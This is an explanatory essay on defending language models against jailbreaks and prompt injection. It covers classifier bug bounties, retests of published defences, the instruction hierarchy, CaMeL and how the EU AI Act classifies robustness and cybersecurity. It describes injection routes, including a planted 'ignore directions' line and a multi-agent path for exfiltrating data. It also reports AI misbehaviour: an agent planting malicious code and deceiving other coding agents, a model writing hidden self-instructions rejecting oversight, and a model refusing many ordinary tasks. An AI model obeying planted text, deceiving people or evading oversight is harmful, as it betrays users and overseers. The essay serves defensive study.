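Training a chatbot against known jailbreaks leaves attackers free to find new ones. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, OpenAI's Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before answering, an approach that doesn't depend on knowing the attack.

Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one, the model had to do arithmetic and ignore planted text meant to make it answer 42. The attacks' success rate often fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Extra reasoning also improves these models' performance on ordinary tasks, which many defences reduce.

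The results were less encouraging for requests that involved real misuse. Attackers kept finding ways to word a request so that answering it didn't clearly break the rules, and in some settings their success rate didn't fall however long the model reasoned. Human graders often disagreed about whether these answers broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the developer's rules to a law and the model to a judge, who can use more time to apply a clear law but not to close a loophole in it.

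If a jailbreak stops working when the model has more time, the model probably misapplied a rule it already had. If the jailbreak still works, the rule itself may be at fault, in which case the failure provides little evidence about the model's values.

Other studies found that the benefit depends on conditions. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) saw similar gains in smaller models that anyone can download, but more reasoning consistently made the models less robust when the intermediate steps were exposed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust. Extra reasoning therefore looks like an addition to adversarial training and a poor substitute for it.

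### Classifiers and universal jailbreaks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that Anthropic used as filters around a chatbot. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway through. The team wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they called a constitution, and had a language model use it to generate training examples for the filters. The filters can block a harmful answer whatever the chatbot's values are, so their success tells us about preventing misuse but almost nothing about whether training fixed those values.

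Sharma and colleagues also chose an unusual success criterion, which was to prevent universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a subject. They chose it because they were worried about people without expertise using a chatbot to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person would need detailed and reliable answers to many questions and couldn't tell which were wrong.

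Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 of them spent an estimated total of 3,000 hours or more, and nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

One report seemed to succeed, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which let some text through after the filter had flagged it. They didn't count this against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers. But an attacker would still have had the text, and a security engineer assessing the whole system would have counted it as a failure.

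The 3,000 hours of testing were on the prototype, which refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The team therefore built a new version and tested it automatically on 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of these worked on the unprotected model and 4.4% on the one with the new filters. The filters raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

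Anthropic then ran a public demonstration for a week in February 2025, in which participants tried to get a chatbot to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. No one got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

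The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could update them or investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, was disappointed by the choice of criterion because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. This objection is stronger for harms that require only one answer, such as writing a convincing threatening letter, than for making a weapon, which takes many steps. An answer about one of those steps may be of little use.

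An average success rate also doesn't show whether a chatbot has a universal jailbreak, a single attack that unlocks every question. A chatbot that fails on 0.1% of attacks could have one, while another that fails on 5% might have none because each successful attack yields only one answer. About 440 of the 10,000 prompts in Anthropic's automated test got through, but that number doesn't show whether any of them would have worked on a whole set of questions.

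### Twelve defences retested

Schwinn and colleagues had doubted that other researchers would retest chatbot defences as thoroughly as they had retested image defences, because running the models costs so much. Later in 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published such a retest in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

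Two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, and the rest mostly dealt with instructions hidden in material a model reads. One of the two adds an optimised instruction to the prompt, and attacks on it succeeded up to 98% of the time. The other, Circuit Breakers, trains the model itself, and attacks on it succeeded 100% of the time. The team checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks hadn't merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

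People were still the best attackers. More than 500 took part in an online contest, and on a subset of the tests they collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automated search. In image research, by contrast, a simple algorithm had been far better than any person at finding attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing chatbots has more in common with computer security, where experts design attacks by hand for each system, than with research on adversarial examples. They add that failing to break a defence never proves it robust.

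Nasr and colleagues used almost the opposite criterion to Anthropic's. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence would hold, not how hard it was to break, whereas Anthropic counted the hours attackers spent. The retest didn't include Anthropic's classifiers, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's results, but it gives good reason to distrust any success rate that comes only from a defence's own designers.

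### Classifiers in 2026

Anthropic again ran its own tests for its next results, but paid outsiders to carry out the attacks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could beat the earlier design with exchanges in which the question and the answer each looked harmless on its own. The researchers replaced the two filters with one that reads the question and answer together, then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed.

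They also counted partial successes, which partly answers Willison's objection. An attack is a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and a universal jailbreak if it gets them for all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
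| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter, then a better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Production version, which first checks the chatbot's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and clear. The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are so small. If the production version had been no better than the separate filters, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different chatbots, and the team changed the questions and the rewards along the way.

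The criteria rank the two middle systems differently. Attackers found high-risk vulnerabilities at almost the same rate in both. The single filter did better on the time each discovery took, since its one universal jailbreak took 100 hours, while high-risk vulnerabilities in the cheaper pair took 33 hours on average. The cheaper pair did better on the number of universal jailbreaks, since attackers in the bounty programme found none. But expert testers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a count of zero depends on who tests the system. The production version's count of zero is based on about 1,700 hours of work.

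A jailbreak can also make the answers it obtains less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, which it normally answered with 74.2% accuracy. Under two jailbreaks that had worked against the older filters, its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49%. Someone who can't check the answers couldn't rely on them in either case. The researchers still found the difference between the two jailbreaks worrying, because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

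By 2026 Rando and colleagues had given their paper a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. The four authors, two of whom were by then at Anthropic, accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they say that worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful answers under attack. Anthropic's figures are compatible with that. They show attackers spending many hours to find an attack that works. Lowd and Meek would have counted that as robustness in a spam filter, but by the worst-case standard, a single success after 30 hours means the defense has failed.

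## Prompt injection as a fault of the model or of the system

Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested dealt with prompt injection. In these attacks, someone other than the user usually plants an instruction in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, which makes the user the victim rather than the attacker.

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to summarise a colleague's email about a meeting, and the email's last line says that AI assistants should reply with a pancake recipe. If Ana gets a pancake recipe, the injection has worked. This one is harmless, but an assistant that can send email might obey a line telling it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, an example from *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). Security engineers had already seen a similar problem in databases.

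### The comparison with SQL injection

In September 2022 Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore the model's directions and write "Haha pwned!!", and GPT-3 did so. The next day Willison (2022) named the attack "prompt injection", after SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A badly written website builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor types into the username box, so a visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a name can delete the list of users. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the username separately, so the database never treats the username as a command.

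Willison wanted the same thing for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data, but didn't know whether anyone could build it. Goodside suggested putting the text to be translated inside quotation marks, and someone soon found a way around that. Others suggested having a second model look for attacks, but an attacker can also tell the second model to report that nothing happened. Within days, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he could beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought separate slots were extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

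In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a database handles commands and data in different ways, so programmers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. If a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve the CV, the model receives that line in the same text as the recruiter's instructions.

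David C, a technical director at the Centre, prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that someone without those privileges tricks into using them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and, judging from how current models work, thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

Modern chatbots receive markers that show whether a passage comes from the developer, the user or a web page, but training alone gives these markers meaning. Willison (2026) describes experiments by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that a passage's style influences models more than its marker does. Attacks that imitated a model's private reasoning were especially effective. When the researchers reworded these attacks to remove the resemblance, the average success rate fell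 from 61% to 10%, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

### Training a model to rank instructions

Wallace and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, compared language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed training models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's first, the user's second, and text from tools such as a web browser last. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits with the higher-ranked ones. They call an instruction that fits "aligned", which adds another meaning of the word, a relation between instructions.

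"The Instruction Hierarchy" trains a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones. It splits requests such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces, places the pieces at different ranks, and trains the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the developer. When instructions conflict, the paper trains the model to answer as if the lower-ranked one were absent.

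The researchers treated every instruction on a web page as conflicting. They trained a second model to plant text in search results that would mislead the first, then trained the first to give the answer it would have given without that text. By this standard, the correct reply to Ana is the summary she would have received if the email had not included its last line.

The training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% against kinds of attack left out of the training, including jailbreaks and text planted in tools other than a browser. On two tests of harmless requests, some of which looked like attacks, the model refused more often than before. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their models were "likely still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks."

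*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) likens the ranking to "no write up", an old rule in computer security under which a less trusted source can't overwrite a more trusted one. But an operating system enforces such a rule every time, whereas a model learns it from examples and may misapply it. When the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model with this training, he concluded that "system instructions are still not a security boundary", as Willison (2024) reported.

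OpenAI has kept improving the method. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training on conflicts simple enough for a short program to mark the answers, such as a user trying to get the model to break a rule to answer only "yes" or "no". This avoids relying on another language model as the judge. On one version of TensorTrust, a game in which attackers try to talk a model into granting access, GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 0.76 to 0.91, which means about one attack in eleven still succeeds. The model also stopped refusing harmless requests in the new training tasks, though its score on a test of which answers are preferred fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

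### Limiting what a fooled model can do

David C recommends designing the system on the assumption that an attacker can take over the model. One simple rule, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model reading somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant that reads email from strangers would then have only the powers Ana would give strangers, which is safe but means it couldn't do much for her.

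CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is designed to keep more of the assistant's usefulness. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it using the example of a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request but never the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, gets Bob's address from it, and sends the reminder.
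2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When the program needs the address, a quarantined model reads the email and returns one. This model can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter labels the address as coming from the email, and therefore as untrusted.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the label against a policy. If the address isn't on a trusted list, it can ask the user for approval.

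Willison had proposed the pair of models in 2023, but without labels on the data. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that a planted instruction could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, so the program would follow the right steps but send the message to the wrong person. The labels, called capabilities, are meant to prevent this. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), they record where each piece of data came from and who may read it.

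Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means the agent's actions must stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The model that writes the plan never sees the agent's emails, so even a cleverly written email can't add a branch to the plan, though it can affect which existing branch the agent takes. This guarantee is much closer to that of a parameterised query than to a success rate, which may be why Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, thought CaMeL seemed "an important advance".

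The guarantee doesn't cover Ana's summary. The quarantined model has to read the email to summarise it, so she may still get a pancake recipe. CaMeL only stops the planted line from making the assistant do something outside the plan, such as forwarding her inbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated outputs as one of three gaps. The others are trust in the user's initial prompt, which could include text pasted from elsewhere, and side channels, through which information leaks indirectly.

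### The cost of the guarantee

Unlike an ordinary assistant, which can read an email and then decide what to do, CaMeL's planner has to decide first. If Ana says "do whatever Bob asks in his email", the planner can't write a useful plan without guessing what Bob might ask. A system that could follow any request in the email would also be open to prompt injection, so some loss of usefulness seems unavoidable.

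Studies disagree about how large the loss is. Many use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, with instructions planted in the material that agents read. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other systems. *SecureClaw* (2026) found that none of 629 attacks got past CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL's code, which may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

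Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on professional tasks that several agents must complete together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem better at planning without seeing the data, so this drop may continue to shrink as models improve.

CaMeL also takes more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that on a typical task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, and an attack that altered the screen's pixels got past even the strongest check in the study. The plan was fixed in advance, but the model still had to interpret a picture, and researchers have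 known since 2013 that altered pixels can fool image classifiers.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also extended AgentDojo to groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

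GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so a company might reasonably question giving up any usefulness for CaMeL's guarantee. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark may lack strong enough attacks, since adaptive attacks elsewhere have succeeded against every leading model tested. Claude Fable 5's low figure should also be read with care, because the model refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even without an attack. The researchers suspect it associated the benchmark with attacks.

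The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL exploited the way agents pass messages to each other. In one demonstration, a user asks the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants. One agent reads the applicant database, where an attacker has planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. That agent and the coordinating agent both treat the planted text as untrusted data and keep to their plans. But the coordinator includes the summary in its request to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the entire request as coming from its user, so it writes a new plan and emails the data to the attacker.

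The guarantee held for each agent but not for the system as a whole. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately, after which no attack succeeded. The change lowered task success by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

### Whether 99% is good enough

A machine-learning researcher would usually be pleased with a defence that blocks 99% of attacks. Willison calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security, because an attacker will look for the other 1%. He argues that it is reasonable to demand a complete fix, because parameterised queries prevent SQL injection every time when programmers apply them correctly, and programmers can correct any mistake that somebody finds.

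If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs only 69 independent attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and sending 69 emails costs almost nothing. Pope's case for accepting 99% reliability in alignment does not apply to prompt injection, because the attackers can adapt to the defence.

In February 2026, Anthropic published success rates for repeated prompt injection attempts, which varied widely by setting. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface and used extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

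These figures also show that the simple calculation can overstate how much retrying helps. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would reach 79% after eight attempts, but it took 200. This is probably because some attacks or situations were much harder than others, and repeating a hopeless attack doesn't help. Still, security engineers would not accept a 57% chance of a break-in.

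How much a failure rate matters also depends on what an attacker can gain and whether anyone is watching. A spam filter is still useful if it misses some messages, but an assistant that holds the passwords to a company's bank account must fail much less often or lose access to them. David C advises companies to log failed actions, since an attacker will probably need several attempts, and the failed ones may reveal the attack before it works.

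In June 2026 Willison described a public challenge in which about 2,000 people tried to get an email assistant to reveal a secret. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6 with written rules against obeying instructions in emails, and none of about 6,000 attempts succeeded. Willison took this as evidence that AI companies' training was making attacks much harder. He still wouldn't use such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might get through.

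Companies made increasingly confident statements that summer. In July, Boris Cherny of Anthropic called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". In August, the company changed the default settings of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that users are no longer asked to approve everything, because an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. Willison reports that an outside firm hired by Anthropic made 720 attempts against Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in this mode, and none succeeded.

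The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. A defence that always failed in 4% of possible scenarios would still have about a 5% chance of passing 72 chosen at random, and real attackers don't choose at random. Later that month Rehberger reported a way around the check. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the attack succeeded in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. One success shows that the check can fail, though five runs are too few to measure reliably how often.

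Willison later accepted a reader's point that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed a planted instruction. The attack exploited the files and software around the model. The company's figure of zero could therefore be correct for prompt injection as the test defined it while the user's computer was still at risk.

Anthropic had a good reason to stop asking users for approval. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command, whereas the automated check would have blocked 89% of these commands. This result also counts against CaMeL, which may prompt users to approve an action when its policies don't determine whether to allow it. Willison agrees that the check is better than constant approval requests, but he wants agents to run in a sandbox, which is software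 that restricts their access to files and networks regardless of the model's output.

In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits the network requests an attacker could use to receive stolen data. OpenAI says that planted instructions can still reach the model and affect its answers. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, recommended the mode for people at elevated risk and said it wasn't meant for everyone, because it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison approved of the design, but inferred that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

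### The model and the system around it

These disagreements are partly about what should be tested. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring et al., 2023) defines an AI model as the parameters that training produces, and an AI system as the model together with its other software, sensors, rules and hardware. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy changes the model, while CaMeL changes only the other parts of the system.

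Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that safety isn't a property of a model. A persuasive email could be for marketing or for fraud, depending on who sends it, to whom, and what it links to, and the model writing it doesn't have that information. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, where the information is available. Prompt injection supports their view, because the same model that only gives a user a recipe could empty her inbox if somebody connected it to different tools, and testing the model alone wouldn't show which would happen.

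Alignment researchers can reply that restricting an agent's actions doesn't determine its goals. A policy may allow an assistant to delete old emails, but it can't specify which ones Ana would want to keep. CaMeL also relies on the model that writes the plan. If that model had goals of its own, it could write a harmful plan, and the interpreter would carry it out unless a policy forbade it. Training a model to rank instructions goes a little further, because the model learns whom to obey. But a perfectly obedient model would still follow a harmful instruction from its developer if no higher rule prohibited it.

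A case from July 2026 supports both sides. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing agents on hacking challenges. The agents had internet access and lacked the usual safeguards against hacking. In the most serious incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, created a second account to vouch for it, and planned a prompt injection against other coding agents. The institute knew of no resulting harm. Willison found the behaviour unsurprising because nothing restricted the agents' access to the network.

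Such a restriction would have protected the project, so the security engineer's criticism is correct. But no outsider had planted an instruction, and the model deceived strangers on its own. An alignment researcher would want to change that behavior, particularly since an agent that works on the internet needs some access to it.

OpenAI reported a stranger case in September. A model in training had to summarise its work so that it could continue with a shorter record. In the summary, it included instructions to itself that it didn't answer to corporations or governments. It then continued the task without mentioning the instructions, and OpenAI saw no change in its behaviour. OpenAI said such cases were extremely rare. Neither ranking sources nor separating out untrusted data deals well with instructions that a model writes for itself.

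### Reporting and repairing flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can report it privately to the company, which releases a patch. The flaw gets a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, and users can check whether they have the patched version. In July 2022, security specialists, AI researchers, lawyers and officials met to discuss whether this process would work for AI.

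In their report on the meeting, Musser and colleagues give several reasons why it might not. A flaw in a model comes from a complicated interaction between the training data and the training method, so nobody can fix it by correcting a line of code. Fixing it may require retraining, which is expensive, can make the model worse at its ordinary work, and may not succeed. A flaw may also exist in one version of a model but not another. People may also disagree about whether something is a flaw. Sunglasses can confuse a face recognition system, for example, but wearing them is hardly an attack.

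The participants nevertheless thought the existing process was broad enough for many AI flaws and saw no need for a separate one. They expected companies to focus on reducing the harm and to keep some systems running with known flaws.

Vendors have mostly treated later cases as faults of the system. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email expose private data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw received a CVE number, and Microsoft patched it. In another case, a researcher got Claude to leak personal details through the links it followed on web pages. Anthropic removed Claude's ability to follow those links, which stopped data from leaking that way but didn't teach the model to distinguish instructions from data.

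A flaw is harder to patch when the attack uses a function the product is meant to have. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft's assistant copy them into new documents, from which they could spread further. The assistant is supposed to read documents and reuse their contents. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before Måløy made it public, but it still had no fix for the whole class of attack.

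## Laws, standards and institutes that had to choose a definition

Microsoft could patch EchoLeak without deciding whether the flaw was a failure of robustness or of security, but the European Union's lawmakers had to distinguish the two because they wrote separate duties for each into the AI Act. Standards bodies, funding agencies and government institutes have faced similar choices. Their definitions can affect what companies have to test and which researchers get funding.

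### Errors and attacks in Article 15

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and puts strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in medical devices or to help decide university admissions and loans. *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The Act never defines robustness, so readers have to work out its meaning from the article's last two paragraphs.

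Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in itself or its surroundings, especially those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. It suggests backups and fail-safe plans, and also covers feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning takes in its own biased outputs as new data.

Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires a system to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. The paragraph lists attacks including data poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality.

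*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that the Act places failures with unintentional causes under robustness and those with deliberate causes under cybersecurity. Most of what adversarial machine learning researchers call robustness is therefore cybersecurity in EU law. A developer could offer accuracy on maliciously altered images as evidence of cybersecurity under Article 15(5), but would need something like accuracy on photographs taken in fog as evidence of robustness under Article 15(4).

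Jailbreaks are harder to classify. Nolte and colleagues place them closer to cybersecurity because they exploit weaknesses to get around a safeguard. But paragraph 5 concerns unauthorised third parties, and a chatbot's user is normally authorised to type anything, so a company could argue that a jailbreak isn't an attack in the Act's sense.

A model that has learned the wrong goal is even harder to classify. Paragraph 5 mentions "model flaws", a term with no settled meaning in machine learning. Nolte and colleagues think it should mean flaws that let somebody exploit a weakness specific to AI. On that reading, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin wouldn't qualify, because nobody exploited it. Its mistake might count as a fault within the system under paragraph 4, especially since the Act defines performance as the ability to achieve an intended purpose. That would make goal misgeneralisation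 a robustness problem in EU law, though I doubt the Act's drafters intended this.

The EU at first treated resistance to attack as part of robustness. Its expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines included it in "technical robustness and safety" and didn't mention cybersecurity. A 2020 white paper still listed attacks under robustness and accuracy. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act was the first official document to move them to cybersecurity. The older meaning remains in recital 27, part of the final Act's explanatory introduction, where technical robustness includes resilience against attempts to alter a system's use. Recitals aren't strictly binding, but a lawyer could cite this one to argue for the broader definition.

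### What the division means for a company

The Act's wording is stricter for errors than for attacks. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attackers, using technical solutions appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this is because a company has more control over its own system's faults than over what attackers do. Security researchers, by contrast, usually set the stricter test for attacks. The difference may be small in practice, because both duties depend on the state of the art and the Act allows some risk to remain.

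Paragraph 4 requires both technical and organisational measures, such as training staff to question strange results, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. Other EU laws on cybersecurity require both, so it is unclear whether the omission lets companies do less. Organisations that use a high-risk system must still take both kinds of measure to follow its instructions, which limits the effect of the omission.

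The EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act counts accidents as cyberthreats. A certificate under that law can show compliance with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as it covers them. A company may therefore use a certificate based on one definition of cybersecurity to satisfy a law based on another.

The definition also determines which paperwork a company can reuse. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on products with digital elements, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's cybersecurity requirements can also count as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, restates this rule but doesn't extend it to robustness, so a company would still need separate evidence that its system copes with errors and faults.

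Companies don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave businesses more time. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive areas such as education and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

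Late standards were one reason for the delay. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to turn the Act's general requirements into detailed specifications. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, records that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still working on the rest. Until they finish, companies have no official way to measure whether their systems are "as resilient as possible", as the Act requires.

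### One error under several definitions

Suppose a university uses an AI system to score application essays, and the system scores any essay containing a certain rare phrase far too high. One applicant uses the phrase because it is common where she grew up, while another has discovered the fault and adds the phrase deliberately. The system makes the same error on both essays, and the university can't tell from the text which applicant meant to exploit it.

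Under Article 15, the innocent essay exposes a lack of robustness and the deliberate one a lack of cybersecurity. Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a weakness is specific to AI by asking whether it would disappear if a program with hand-written rules replaced the model. A program that scored only exam grades would ignore the phrase, so this weakness is specific to AI. The same program wouldn't stop someone from breaking into the university's database and changing the scores, so that weakness is an ordinary security problem.

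The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. Qi and colleagues note that the framework lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. For safety, it refers readers to practice in fields such as transport and healthcare, and for security, to NIST's own cybersecurity framework. It groups robustness with validity and reliability, separately from both safety and security, and defines it as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances". But it discusses adversarial examples and poisoning under security.

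NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is narrower because it covers only attacks. It classifies the deliberate essay as an evasion attack that violates integrity and leaves out the innocent essay.

ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard on AI terms, defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". This covers both essays, whatever the applicants intended. NIST's definition has "a variety of" where this one has "any", a difference that resembles the one between average and worst-case error. A system that works in many circumstances can meet NIST's definition, but if a court took the ISO/IEC definition literally, a single failing input would mean the system did not meet it.

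| Text | Phrase used innocently | Phrase used to exploit the fault |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Robustness | Cybersecurity |
| EU Cybersecurity Act | Arguably cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| NIST risk framework | Robustness, under validity and reliability | Security |
| NIST attack taxonomy | Not covered | Evasion, violating integrity |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Robustness | Robustness |

The developer could probably fix both cases by retraining the system on essays that contain the phrase, but would still have to decide which duty the fix satisfies. A supplier that sells in Europe and the United States might describe the same test differently to different customers.

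### Research funding

Funding agencies have divided the subject in much the same way. Qi and colleagues report that the US National Science Foundation's programme on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, paid for such work through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). In that name, "robustness" means roughly what Article 15 calls cybersecurity.

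The National Science Foundation's programme could therefore have funded research on the innocent essay but not on the deliberate one. The foundation funds security research through other programmes and may have wanted to avoid duplication, so the division doesn't show that it thought attacks unimportant. The division is more awkward for researchers who suspect that the two problems have a common solution, as Hendrycks and colleagues did in 2021 when they suggested that work on rare events and adversaries might merge.

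Speakers on a panel convened by a federal advisory committee also disagreed about the scope of NIST's own AI Safety Institute. Some worried about how broad the definition of AI safety had become, while others replied that the institute couldn't meet its safety goals without a broad one.

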